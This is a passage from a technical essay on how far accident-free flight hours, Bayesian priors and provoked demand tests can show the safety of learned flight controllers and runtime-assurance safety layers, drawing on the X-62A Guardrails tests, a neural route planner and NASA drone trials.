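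Civil targets are stricter. The limit for catastrophic failures on large airliners is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the limits for the next two grades of severity, hazardous and major, are about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Each limit applies to a single kind of failure, not the whole aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 10% chance of happening even once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They don't find this limit excessive, because an airliner has many critical systems. They add that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophistication needed to protect a crew from the enemy conflicts with the simple design that makes equipment safer for the crew.

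### A constant rate, independent flights and one system

Software can have an accident rate even if the same input always produces the same output. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that the randomness comes from the software's surroundings. These present an unpredictable sequence of inputs, and the software handles some of them wrongly, so failures arrive at random times even though the software never changes. The rate therefore depends on both the software and its operational profile.

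If the accident rate varied during the flights, 3/T still bounds the average rate over the hours flown, because the chance of an accident-free record depends only on the total risk over those hours. The assumption of a constant rate matters when an analyst uses the bound to predict the risk in the next hour. On the X-62A, for example, an hour of defensive manoeuvres is weak evidence about the risk in the later nose-to-nose passes.

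Flights are independent if, at a given accident rate, the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Test flights may not be independent, because they often come in groups that repeat a manoeuvre with the same software in similar weather. Suppose that 21 flights fell into seven groups of three, and that a controller would crash either on every flight in a group or on none. The 21 flights would then count as only seven independent flights, and the upper limit on the accident rate would rise from 13% to 35%. Real flights presumably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown to the calculation, the chance that a run fails when the previous run failed.

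The X-62A's record fits the assumption of one unchanged system least well, because engineers changed the software and swapped controllers throughout the flights. If each of ACE's 21 flights had used a different version, each version would have had only one accident-free flight. The upper limit q on a version's chance of an accident per flight would then come from 1 − q = 0.05, which gives 95%.

The flights can still be pooled, but the 13% limit then applies to the average accident probability of the versions flown, not to the latest version or any other single version. It holds for the average because 21 clean flights are never more likely when the versions have different accident probabilities than when they all have the average probability. If 20 versions were perfect and one had a 90% chance of crashing, the average would be about 4%, which is below the limit, and one campaign in ten would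 still end without an accident.

The latest version of a program may be less safe than the average version, even though engineers change software to improve it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They see no way to become confident in a fix except by running the repaired program for a long time without trouble. Confidence is harder to gain after retraining, because retraining can alter every weight in a network at once, whereas a conventional repair may change only a few lines of code.

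Runtime assurance provides a better argument for pooling flight hours across versions of the learned part. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a verified safety subsystem keeps the overall accident rate far below that of the learned part alone, the overall rate may stay roughly constant as the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because changing the learned part also changes the failures that the safety subsystem has to catch. The argument fits the X-62A fairly well, because its safety trips stayed the same while the controllers changed. But the argument depends on the safety subsystem working, so the pooled hours can't be used as evidence that it works.

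### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

Butler and Finelli use the word "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Their main example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy would have to be tested for about 1.1 million years to reach its first expected failure, and one failure is too few for a satisfactory estimate. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait for that first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli doubt that developers of such expensive systems can often afford to test more than ten.

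Butler and Finelli then consider a shortcut, in which a developer tests a program, repairs each fault as it appears, and extrapolates the improvement in reliability. The equations used for this are called reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six successive versions. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target in their example. Under the fitted model, the program in the experiment would reach that level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the experiment's other five programs, the last fault that needed repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

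The shortcut fails because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so those that remain tend to be rarer. Littlewood and Strigini show this in a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

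Faster testing would help in principle. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month could demonstrate ultrareliability in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight control needs at least ten inputs a second, so they saw no way to shorten its testing. They assumed that tests run no faster than real time, and modern simulators are not limited to that speed. Developers who can run billions of simulations for training can probably run billions more for testing. But those runs would bound the failure rate only in the simulator. An official on the AACO programme told the Air Force Research Laboratory that finding the differences between simulation and live flight was a critical reason for flying the controllers.

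Littlewood and Strigini come to a similar conclusion by another route, Bayesian inference. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, the *prior*, and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate, they show that the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

This observer would give a system an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After 17 failure-free hours, the observer would give the X-62A a 50% chance of another 17 and a 15% chance of another 100. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

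The figures for the X-62A are too pessimistic because people who let a pilot board an aircraft already know something about it. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such prior knowledge can help, but they want it justified. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. The observer must already more or less believe this before testing starts.

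They look for evidence that could support such a belief and find most of it weak. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next attempt a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding, which is 11/12 after ten successes. A mathematical proof applies to the real system only as far as its model is accurate. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, though in their view not dramatically more.

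Littlewood and Strigini advise against designs that need ultra-high reliability from any single piece of software. They mention a British nuclear industry guideline against assuming a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Designers who accept that limit have to add separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini also favour monitors that are as independent as possible of the main control system, and runtime assurance is consistent with that advice. If a demand arose once in 1,000 hours and the safety layer failed once in 10,000 demands, d·p would be 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing that rate directly would take 30 million accident-free hours, while each of the two factors is a far more modest claim. However, the figure leaves out u and s, and testers can support the one-in-10,000 factor only by observing demands.

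### Combining flight hours with prior evidence

Engineers seldom know enough to give a probability for every possible accident rate, but they may be able to defend a single statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate meets our design goal". In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the analyst starts with such a statement and, of all the priors that agree with it, uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

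Suppose the engineers want to claim a rate below r, their stricter design goal is g, and their prior confidence that the system meets the goal is θ. After T accident-free hours, the theorem by Zhao and colleagues gives a confidence in the claim of at least

**θe^(−gT) / [θe^(−gT) + (1 − θ)e^(−rT)]**

The least favourable prior puts all of the remaining doubt at a rate just above r, because clean hours are slowest to expose a system that only barely misses the claim. For 95% confidence, the hours needed are

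**T = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (r − g)**

If r is 10⁻⁵ per hour, g is 10⁻⁷ and θ is 90%, the engineers need about 75,000 clean hours, a quarter of the 300,000 that the zero-failure bound requires. Zhao and colleagues find the same ratio for self-driving cars. Under the zero-failure bound, a company would need 275 million miles without a fatality to claim that its cars cause fatal accidents no more often than human drivers do. It would need 69 million if it was 90% sure beforehand that its cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers.

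The required hours depend heavily on the prior. At 94% prior confidence, the 75,000 hours fall to about 19,000, and at 95% the engineers could make the claim without flying. At 50%, they would need nearly 300,000 hours, so conservative inference would save almost nothing, and at 10% they would need about 520,000. A short record adds very little confidence. With the same claim and 90% prior confidence, 17 clean hours raise the confidence to 90.0015%.

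Zhao and colleagues expect the prior to come from simulation, verification of the safety subsystem, and above all history, meaning the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved sound over long use. An aircraft with runtime assurance is a good candidate for such a prior because its safety layer is simple enough to verify. But by the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), an observer who starts with no opinion needs eight similar systems, all successful, to reach 90% confidence from history. Engineers would have to find eight safety layers, each with enough service to show that it met the goal, and then argue that the new one resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

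After an accident, the prior can increase the mileage needed to support a claim. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, one fatality has occurred and the company wants to claim a somewhat lower rate. It would need 3.9 billion miles with the 90% prior, compared with about 1.2 billion if it had started by treating all rates as equally likely. No number of accident-free hours can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the engineers said nothing about rates below it.

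The method can also carry experience from one software version to the next, if the engineers can say how sure they are that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has flown its 75,000 accident-free hours. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no hours of its own. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 21,000 accident-free hours, and if they are 80% sure, about 190,000. The last figure is more than the old version needed because the engineers began with direct confidence that the old version met its goal, but have only a doubtful comparison for the new one. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, and note that discarding relevant evidence may be unwise too.

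When a fleet enters service gradually, a clean record has a more modest use, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call bootstrapping confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how operators deploy in stages and predict safe operation only over a limited period ahead. Each safe stage then supports a firmer prediction for the next.

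Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system has no fault that could cause an accident, but know nothing about how high the accident rate would be if it had one. After T accident-free hours, the chance of another T accident-free hours is at least 97%. A very dangerous system would almost certainly have crashed already, and a slightly dangerous one will probably survive the next stage as well. The 97% comes from the worst case between these, in which a faulty system would have about 0.7 expected accidents per T hours. If the operators planned to fly ten times as long as before, the guarantee would fall to about 93%. The guarantee is stronger for short steps, which suits a test programme, but it still depends on the engineers' initial 90% confidence.

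Salako and Muhammad also warn that even a worst-case calculation from a crude record can be more favourable than the full log would justify. They study monitors that decide whether a self-driving car needs to intervene. Their invented example is a log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. An assessor who sees only "four failures" can't tell how many were dangerous. A record that contains only the word "accident-free" is cruder still, because it leaves out everything short of a crash.

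### Where regulators accept hours

Civil aviation doesn't rely on statistical predictions of software reliability. Littlewood and Strigini quote guidance from around 1990 that sets no numerical targets for software errors because the available methods were not trustworthy enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes almost the same statement from DO-178C. The paper contrasts this with IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, which highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

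DO-178C lets a developer claim some credit for a product's service history if the software stayed under configuration control, operators reported its problems reliably, and the earlier use resembled the proposed one. The developer also has to account for changes made during that history. The hours then support a wider case for the software, and regulators don't have to infer an accident rate from them. The X-62A's controllers would be weak candidates for this credit because their versions changed so often. Its safety trips, which went unchanged for long periods, might be quite good candidates if someone had kept the records.

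For small drones, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and accepts a set number of failure-free hours as the main evidence of reliability. In the FAA's durability-and-reliability testing, a manufacturer flies the drone in all the conditions it is meant for. The drone must complete the hours without a failure that causes a loss of control, an escape from its permitted area or an emergency landing outside a planned site. Riskier operations require more hours.

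A hypothetical example shows why this can be reasonable. Three hundred hours without a crash would bound the crash rate at one per 100 hours, which is far too high for an airliner. But if only one drone crash in 10,000 injured someone, the bound on injuries would be one per million hours. Most of that safety would come from the low chance of hitting anyone. In principle, a learned controller could pass such a test because the FAA judges outcomes rather than code, but the controller would have to stay unchanged while the hours accumulated. Military test ranges also lower the chance that a crash hurts someone. An XQ-58A crash over a nearly empty part of a range would probably have destroyed the aircraft without injuring anyone, so the Air Force could reasonably fly it without proof of a low accident rate.

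The test programmes seldom claim an accident rate. Kohler quotes Col. Valpiani saying that the dogfights showed machine learning in the air "can be executed safely and responsibly", which describes how the team ran its tests. The officials who spoke to the Air Force Research Laboratory said they flew to compare the controllers with their simulations, improve the algorithms and correct the models of the aircraft. Updating the controllers frequently helps with all of these, even though it undermines any estimate of an accident rate. To produce a useful estimate, the Air Force would have had to freeze one controller and fly it for longer than the X-62A is likely to last, and it would have learned much less from each flight.

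## What trips show, and what their absence leaves unknown

A trip is evidence against the controller, but if the aircraft then recovers, it is also evidence that the safety layer works. An engineer can therefore learn more about the safety layer from a record with many trips than from a record with none. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), of NASA, write that the success of measures such as runtime monitoring is difficult to assess properly. Much of the difficulty is in counting demands, because only demands provide direct evidence about p, the failure probability per demand.

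### Estimating p from demands

Suppose demands arise at a constant rate d, and the safety layer fails on each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that T hours contain exactly n demands, and that the safety layer handles all of them, is

**[e^(−dT) (dT)ⁿ / n!] × (1 − p)ⁿ**

The part in brackets depends only on d, and the rest depends only on p. If n is zero, the rest equals 1 for every value of p, so a record without demands is as likely with a perfect safety layer as with one that is switched off.

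The 3/T bound applies to demands as it does to accidents, so if no demand arises in 100 flight hours, d is below 0.03 per hour with 95% confidence. But p could still be anything from 0 to 1, and an engineer who estimated it at 50% before the flights has no reason to change that estimate.

If demands did arise and the safety layer handled every one, the upper limit on p comes from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. About 300 successes bring this limit below 1%, and about 3,000 bring it below 0.1%, provided the demands are representative of those the aircraft will meet in use. A single failure raises the number of demands needed for the 1% limit from about 300 to about 470. If demands arose naturally once in 100 hours, 300 of them would take 30,000 flight hours. Provoking ten an hour would reduce that to 30 hours.

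If the 100 hours had instead contained 40 demands and the safety layer had handled them all, the demand rate would be about 0.4 per hour and p would be below 7.2%, so d·p would be below about 0.03 per hour. The demand-free record gives the same limit on d·p, since p can't exceed 1. But if the aircraft moved to busier airspace where demands arose once an hour, and p stayed the same, the record with 40 demands would limit the accident rate from covered hazards to about 0.07 per hour, while the demand-free record would limit it only to one per hour.

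Trips are an imperfect count of demands. Some trips are false, and if half of the 40 were false, the limit on p would rise from 7.2% to 14%. A list of trips also leaves out every demand the monitor missed, so it can show how often the switch and the fallback work once the monitor has acted, but not how often the monitor fails to act.

It can be hard to tell whether a trip was false, because once the fallback has turned the aircraft away from a limit, nobody can see whether the aircraft would have crossed it. To find out, engineers have to simulate the rest of the flight without the intervention, or fly with the safety layer disconnected. NASA did the latter with a small eight-rotor drone. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe 61 flights in which the safety software logged the manoeuvres it would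 have commanded but had no connection to the autopilot. In 54 later flights, it could command the autopilot. The autopilot was a commercial product, but the method would also suit a learned controller. With the safety layer disconnected, a false trip appears as an alarm after which the aircraft crosses no limit, and a missed demand appears as a crossed limit without an alarm. Crossing a limit has to be harmless in these tests, so NASA flew over an empty range and added virtual buildings and crowds.

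### Reading a record with no trips

At least five explanations fit a record with no trips, and more than one may be true of the same flight.

| Explanation | What it would mean | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller behaved well | d is low for this controller | How close the aircraft came to each limit, compared with a cruder controller on the same test points |
| The tests were easy | d is low only in these conditions | The conditions flown, compared with the operational profile |
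| The limits were loose | The monitor ignored behaviour that a stricter one would have stopped | The threshold settings, and a replay of the flight data with tighter ones |
| The monitor missed demands | p is high, and the aircraft was lucky | A separate reconstruction of when the monitor should have acted |
| A pilot stepped in first | Demands arose or were about to, but the safety layer didn't face them | The time and reason of every takeover, and a simulation of what would have followed |

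When a controller causes no trips, it is hard to tell from its flights alone whether it behaved well or the tests were easy, because either would keep the aircraft well away from its limits. Flying a crude autopilot through the same test points helps, because if it also causes no trips, the points were easy.

NASA's drone flights show the effect of the threshold. The safety software tripped when the drone came within 50 feet of a virtual building. With a 20-foot threshold, a pass at 30 feet would not have appeared in a list of trips. On one flight, the drone crossed several virtual buildings and populated areas before its first trip, because neither its distance from the buildings nor the estimated risk to people had reached its threshold. If the thresholds were wrong, those minutes may not have been uneventful.

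Finding missed demands requires a second source of information about where the hazard was. ASSURE, a group of universities that researches drones for the FAA, used one to test systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. It flew three equipped aircraft against four types of intruder in 22 flights over four days, then calculated when each intruder had been within the system's field of view and compared those times with when the system triggered an avoidance manoeuvre. One system took an average of 10.8 seconds to trigger, which ASSURE considered unexpectedly high and probably the result of skewed data. At a closing speed of 100 knots, two aircraft come more than half a kilometre nearer in that time. The average excludes intruders that the system never detected, because they have no delay to measure.

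When a pilot or another system takes over, the takeover can unintentionally hide a situation that required the safety software to act. In another NASA flight, the drone was nearing a virtual building when its telemetry signal weakened, and the autopilot's failsafe turned it towards a landing site before the safety software reacted to the building. Ancel and colleagues could see this because they had logged both systems. The pilot then flew the approach again. Later in the flight, the battery monitor recommended an immediate landing. The pilot disconnected the safety software, put the drone into a hover, flew it by hand towards the launch point and landed it with the autopilot's software. A summary might record a low-battery warning followed by a safe landing, without showing that the safety software never completed the recommended landing.

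The NASA flights also used a separate monitor to check that the autopilot could safely carry out each command before receiving it. This monitor never rejected a command in flight, because the software that generated the commands produced only valid ones. The flights therefore gave no evidence that the monitor would reject a bad command, and the team relied on laboratory tests for that.

Nobody has published a count of automatic trips for the X-62A's learned controllers, so outsiders can't tell whether there were any.

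### How Guardrails decides when to act

Testers can remove much of this guesswork by provoking demands on the safety layer, because they then know that it should act and when. Singletary and colleagues flew Guardrails, a blending filter, on the X-62A in a campaign of provoked tests in September 2024 and published the results in March 2026.

Guardrails represents each limit by a function h, which is positive while the aircraft is inside the limit. For an altitude floor, h is the aircraft's height above the floor. A diving aircraft may still be above the floor but unable to pull out in time, so Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if its backup manoeuvre started immediately. In the X-62A tests, this manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter.

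The prediction has to pass two checks. The aircraft must stay inside every limit along the whole predicted path, and it must end in a *backup set*, a set of states in which the backup controller can keep it safe from then on. For the X-62A, this meant the states in which the half-turn was complete. If h_b is a function that is positive inside the backup set, Guardrails combines the two checks as

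**h_I = min { the smallest h along the predicted path, h_b at the end of the path }**

The aircraft is in the safe set if h_I is zero or more. An aircraft in this set can always stay in it by flying the manoeuvre that Guardrails has just predicted.

An aircraft needs room to turn away from a boundary. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is speed, φ is the bank angle and g is gravitational acceleration. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. A jet flying straight at a boundary would have to begin that turn at least 2.4 kilometres away, or 12 seconds before reaching it, and earlier still to allow for rolling into the bank.

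Guardrails uses h_I to set λ, the weight that blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

**command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I))**

At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Deep inside the set, λ is close to 0 and the pilot barely notices the filter. The constant β sets how sharply λ rises near the edge. Singletary and colleagues prove that this mixture keeps the modelled aircraft in the safe set whatever the pilot commands.

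Because λ never reaches zero, analysts have to choose the value at which a trip starts. With a threshold of λ = 0.05, a trip starts at 4.3 times the margin it would with a threshold of λ = 0.5.

Guardrails handles load factor, the g-force on the aircraft and its crew, more simply. It changes any command outside the allowed range to the nearest limit, without predicting an escape.

### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

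The team flew 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot was the primary controller throughout and was instructed to try to violate the limits.

The permitted load factor range was 0.2 to 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick to request far more than 4 g, Guardrails limited the command to 4 g.

In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, tried for a time to climb through the ceiling, and then tried to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. Because λ remained below 1, the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly when the pilot steered away from a limit.

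The next test used a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. The pilot flew straight at it, and Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying alongside the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence. With λ close to 1, Guardrails overrode nearly all of the pilot's input and the jet held its course.

The remaining published tests each involved more than one limit. In one, the pilot approached the geofence in a shallow descent to reach the fence and the floor at about the same time. In another, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees beside the fence. A level turn at that angle requires 3.9 g, just below the load limit. The pilot flew away, then turned hard back towards the fence with the nose down for a second attempt. The longest test lasted ten minutes and included several attempts to breach the fence, the floor and the load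 limit.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate on the 14 test points. The aircraft never crossed the altitude limits or the geofence in the tests they plot, which is an impressive result for a first flight campaign with this kind of filter on a full-size aeroplane. However, it exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g in three of those tests. Guardrails kept its commands within the limits, but the aircraft overshot those commands by more than the model predicted.

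Whether these overshoots count as failures depends on what the 4 g limit was for. An F-16 can withstand about 9 g, so a brief excursion above 4 g did no harm. In ASTM's terms, the limit was more like the threshold at which the monitor acts than a bound the aircraft must never cross. If the wings could have withstood only 4 g, the same result would have been a failure. Singletary and colleagues suggest capping the command slightly below the true limit or using a better model of the actuators.

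The aircraft also bounced gently near an altitude limit while the pilot pushed against the limit. As the aircraft approached it, λ rose and the backup pushed the aircraft away. λ then fell, and the pilot pushed the aircraft back. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced the bouncing, but the team thought it was more important to leave the pilot some control.

Some tests involved rapid losses of speed, a more serious observation that Singletary and colleagues mention only in their discussion of future work. Guardrails had no limit on speed, and its model of the aircraft left out changes in speed. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point, assumed that it always faces exactly where it is going, and ignored wind. Singletary and colleagues defend such simplifications by noting that similar filters have kept drones and walking robots safe with even cruder models. That defence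 is reasonable for the limits they tested, but it doesn't cover a hazard that the model can't represent. An F-16 that loses too much speed may stop responding properly to the commands meant to save it. In the accident-rate equation, speed loss belongs to u if the pilot causes it and to s if the backup turn does.

If the 14 test points were independent demands and all succeeded, p is below about 19%. If all the points in a flight would have succeeded or failed together, the record amounts to five successes and the limit rises to 45%. If the three tests with load overshoots count as failures, the limit is 47% even with 14 independent points.

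There were more than 14 demands, because some test points contained several. Thirty successes would lower the limit to 9.5%, but a second attempt on the same geofence a minute after the first adds little independent evidence. Some of the extra demands are also unclear. During the second attempt on the geofence, the aircraft reached the altitude floor, but the pilot pulled up and Guardrails only held the pull to 4 g. That part of the test provides some evidence about the load limit but little about the floor.

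These percentages alone are not a fair measure of Guardrails, which is also supported by a proof. The proof covers every possible pilot command, but it is useful only if the real aircraft stays close enough to the model, which the flights had to show. Counting passes and failures is a poor way to show this, because a run that clears the floor by 1,000 feet counts the same as one that clears it by ten. Engineers could learn more from the same 14 points by comparing each predicted escape path with the path the aircraft flew, then using the errors to work out how large a safety margin the next campaign needs.

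### A learned planner with an automatic alternative

Collins Aerospace and Boeing came closer than Guardrails to testing an automatic fallback with a learned controller in command. In a flight test that Collins reported in 2022, a neural network planned routes around another aircraft, and runtime assurance could substitute a different route. The test used two light aircraft, one acting as the intruder.

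*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the learned part, a network that learned to avoid an intruder aircraft over about a million encounters in a simplified two-dimensional simulation. When the aircraft needs to avoid another, software runs the network forward in this simulation and turns the result into 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart. The existing flight controller of a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, then flies the aircraft along these waypoints. The team had found that sending the network's outputs directly to the controller caused oscillations.

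In more than 10,000 simulated encounters with random starting conditions, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the intruder so close that a conflict was probably unavoidable. The 98% figure depends on favourable assumptions, because the simulation contained only one intruder, which flew straight, never reacted, and had a perfectly known position. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network fails too often to work alone and needs a safety layer. They date a live demonstration at Moses Lake, Washington, to 2021, which was probably part of the campaign that Collins reported in 2022.

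*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides, shows the safety layer. The intruder's position came from ADS-B, the radio signal aircraft use to broadcast their location. After an alert, the neural network and a separate backup planner each proposed a route. The monitor predicted the paths of the intruder and the Caravan under each proposal and assessed whether the aircraft would stay well clear of each other. A selector then chose which plan to send onwards. A trip in this design means that the selector chose the backup plan. Because the network proposes a whole route, the monitor can reject a bad plan before the aircraft starts to follow it, whereas Guardrails has to respond to each command as it comes. The monitor can still be wrong if the intruder later turns.

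Cofer presents four kinds of demonstration: ordinary encounters from various angles, a moving area of bad weather, a deliberately defective network, and replanning to extend how far ahead the monitor could assess the route. The defective network was used to create situations where runtime assurance needed to intervene, as was the network trained only on morning images in the taxiing demonstration.

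Neither Cofer's slides nor the Boeing paper reports how many encounters were flown, how often the selector chose the backup, or how far apart the aircraft passed. They support the claim that engineers can build and fly such a system, but they don't support any limit on p. The flights still matter because the automatic fallback was another planner, not a person, and because the primary's mistakes could come from a trained network.

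Cofer's slides also report that his team analyzed the network with Marabou, a program that searches for inputs on which a neural network breaks a stated rule. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction at a dangerously short distance, but not always from an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance. The full analysis found unexpected outputs in five of the six kinds of encounter it covered. In one test, changing the inputs by 0.02, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1, changed a strong left turn into a right turn. The team believes the training simulation rarely reached these situations, so the network had little chance to learn from them.

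The network had already flown when the team published these findings. A network can handle a few well-chosen encounters smoothly and still behave badly in others, which nobody would find by flying typical encounters. The findings don't show that the complete system was unsafe, because the safety layer's job was to reject bad plans. But a learned controller may need that layer to intervene in situations testers wouldn't think to try.

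### Whether provoked demands resemble a learned controller's

A limit on p applies only to the mix of demands that produced it. If a fraction wᵢ of demands are of type i, and the safety layer fails on that type with probability pᵢ, then

**p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …**

In an invented example, a safety layer fails on 0.1% of slow approaches to a single limit and on 20% of fast approaches to two limits at once. If 99% of the provoked demands are slow, p in the tests is 0.3%, and the safety layer has about a 40% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If 30% of a learned controller's demands are fast approaches to two limits, p in use is about 6%, about 20 times as high as in the tests.

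There is a good argument that provoked tests are harder on a safety layer than ordinary flying. The pilot in the Guardrails tests tried to break the limits and kept trying after the filter intervened. A learned controller trained to respect a geofence would usually cross it only by mistake, and might turn away by itself a moment later. Testers can also try the hardest combinations far more often than they would occur in ordinary flying. If the safety layer holds up against a determined pilot, most accidental approaches should be easier to handle.

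But a neural network might be harder for the filter to handle than a determined pilot. A person moves the stick at a limited rate and tends to push steadily in one direction, whereas a network can reverse its command at every time step. The bouncing near the altitude limit came from the interaction between the pilot and the filter, so it would probably look different with a network as the primary controller. It might disappear, or the network might respond to each push from the filter in a way that makes the next bounce larger. Fourteen tests with a human pilot don't show which would happen.

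It also matters when a learned controller makes mistakes. In the simulations by Osipychev and colleagues, the network mostly failed when the intruder started very close, which would have left a backup planner little room to maneuver. The network and the backup may therefore tend to fail together. A tester who puts a defective network into an ordinary encounter gives the backup plenty of room, so the backup could succeed in every such test and still fail in many of the encounters where the real network fails.

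The surroundings also change the safety layer's behaviour. In 2026, Reliable Robotics staged encounters between an autonomous Caravan and other aircraft near a California airport. AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) reports that the FAA's collision-avoidance algorithm, ACAS X, behaved differently near the airport than it does en route. Three hundred successes in open sky would therefore be weak evidence about the next encounter in an airport's traffic pattern. The type of intruder aircraft might matter too. The FAA's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report Reliable Robotics* reports that these tests used a Cessna 182 and a small drone.

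Tests with virtual hazards may leave out whole parts of the problem. Ancel and colleagues write that their virtual buildings and crowds gave good verification results but did not achieve full validation. The tests could show that the software reacted correctly to a building in its database, but not whether a database of a real city would be complete or how well satellite navigation would work among tall buildings. The team also didn't set out to evaluate how the autopilot flew after the safety software changed its mode. The flights mainly tested the monitor and the switch, and a limit on p also requires evidence about the fallback.

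Test teams can make the demands they provoke more like those a learned controller causes by itself. Hobbs and colleagues planned a formation-flying test of the safety layer with both a scripted primary controller and the learned one. The script guarantees that demands occur and lets the team repeat them exactly, while flying the learned controller shows what kinds of demand it causes. A team could also run the learned controller through millions of simulated flights, collect the cases in which it approached a limit, and fly a sample of them. Marabou's results could also supply test points, since each input on which the network misbehaves describes a situation that a pilot could try to set up in the air.

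A small drone costs little to lose, so testers can let a network create its own demands on the runtime assurance. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes small drones that stood in for spacecraft, controlled by trained neural networks and protected by runtime assurance. A small drone's dynamics differ too much from a fighter's for its failure rate to apply to the fighter, but the ways a network approaches a limit may be similar enough to help in designing tests for a larger aircraft.

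On a full-size aircraft, a well-trained controller may place too few demands on the safety layer to show how well the layer works. A team could then fly earlier versions of the same network, saved partway through training, which would make more mistakes in the same number of hours. These mistakes would come from a neural network rather than being invented by a test pilot. But training removes the common mistakes first, so the rare ones left in the finished controller may differ in kind, and the safety layer might handle them less well.

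## From test ranges to operational use

Test teams keep learned controllers safe partly by choosing where, when and against whom they fly. Each choice excludes some situations, so an accident-free record contains no direct evidence about them. This gap matters because the Air Force wants to use software of this kind outside test ranges, in uncrewed combat aircraft that will meet bad weather, damaged sensors and opponents who don't follow a test plan.

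### How the test teams limited the risk

The most specific public limits come from Shield AI, one of ACE's developers. Its *Autonomy for the World* gives two of the X-62A's "knock-it-off" criteria, the conditions for stopping an engagement: a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. The altitude limit leaves time to correct errors. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots loses about 480 feet a second, so it takes about 20 seconds to fall 10,000 feet but only about one second to fall 500. A controller that misjudged its height for five seconds would cause a stopped engagement in the tests but a crash at low level, and only the crash would appear in accident figures.

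Public accounts of the dogfights don't give rules for weather or traffic. Hobbs and colleagues included such rules in their plan for a formation-flying test on the X-62A or a Learjet. The plan allows flights only in daylight and in weather clear enough for visual flying. The lead aircraft flies preplanned manoeuvres, and the only other traffic nearby is a photo aircraft at a safe distance. If another aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes over until it has gone. If anything else unexpected happens, the pilots take control and end the test. The plan assumes that someone will notice the unexpected event. Hobbs and colleagues also list icing, loss of satellite positioning, data dropouts and loss of sensing as conditions that could lead to an accident. An operational aircraft would sometimes have to operate in these conditions, which is one reason they call their analysis a subset of what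 an operational system would need.

DARPA reported at the time that the X-62A's opponents and weapons in December 2022 were simulated. The aircraft could not collide with a simulated opponent, and such an opponent's position is known exactly unless engineers add errors to it. The airspace boundaries were real, however, and according to the Air Force Research Laboratory the controllers kept the aircraft inside them while manoeuvring.

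| Measure | Danger it reduces | What the flights then leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pilot | Any hazard the pilot notices in time | What would have happened without a takeover |
| Altitude floor | Hitting the ground | Mistakes made too low to recover from |
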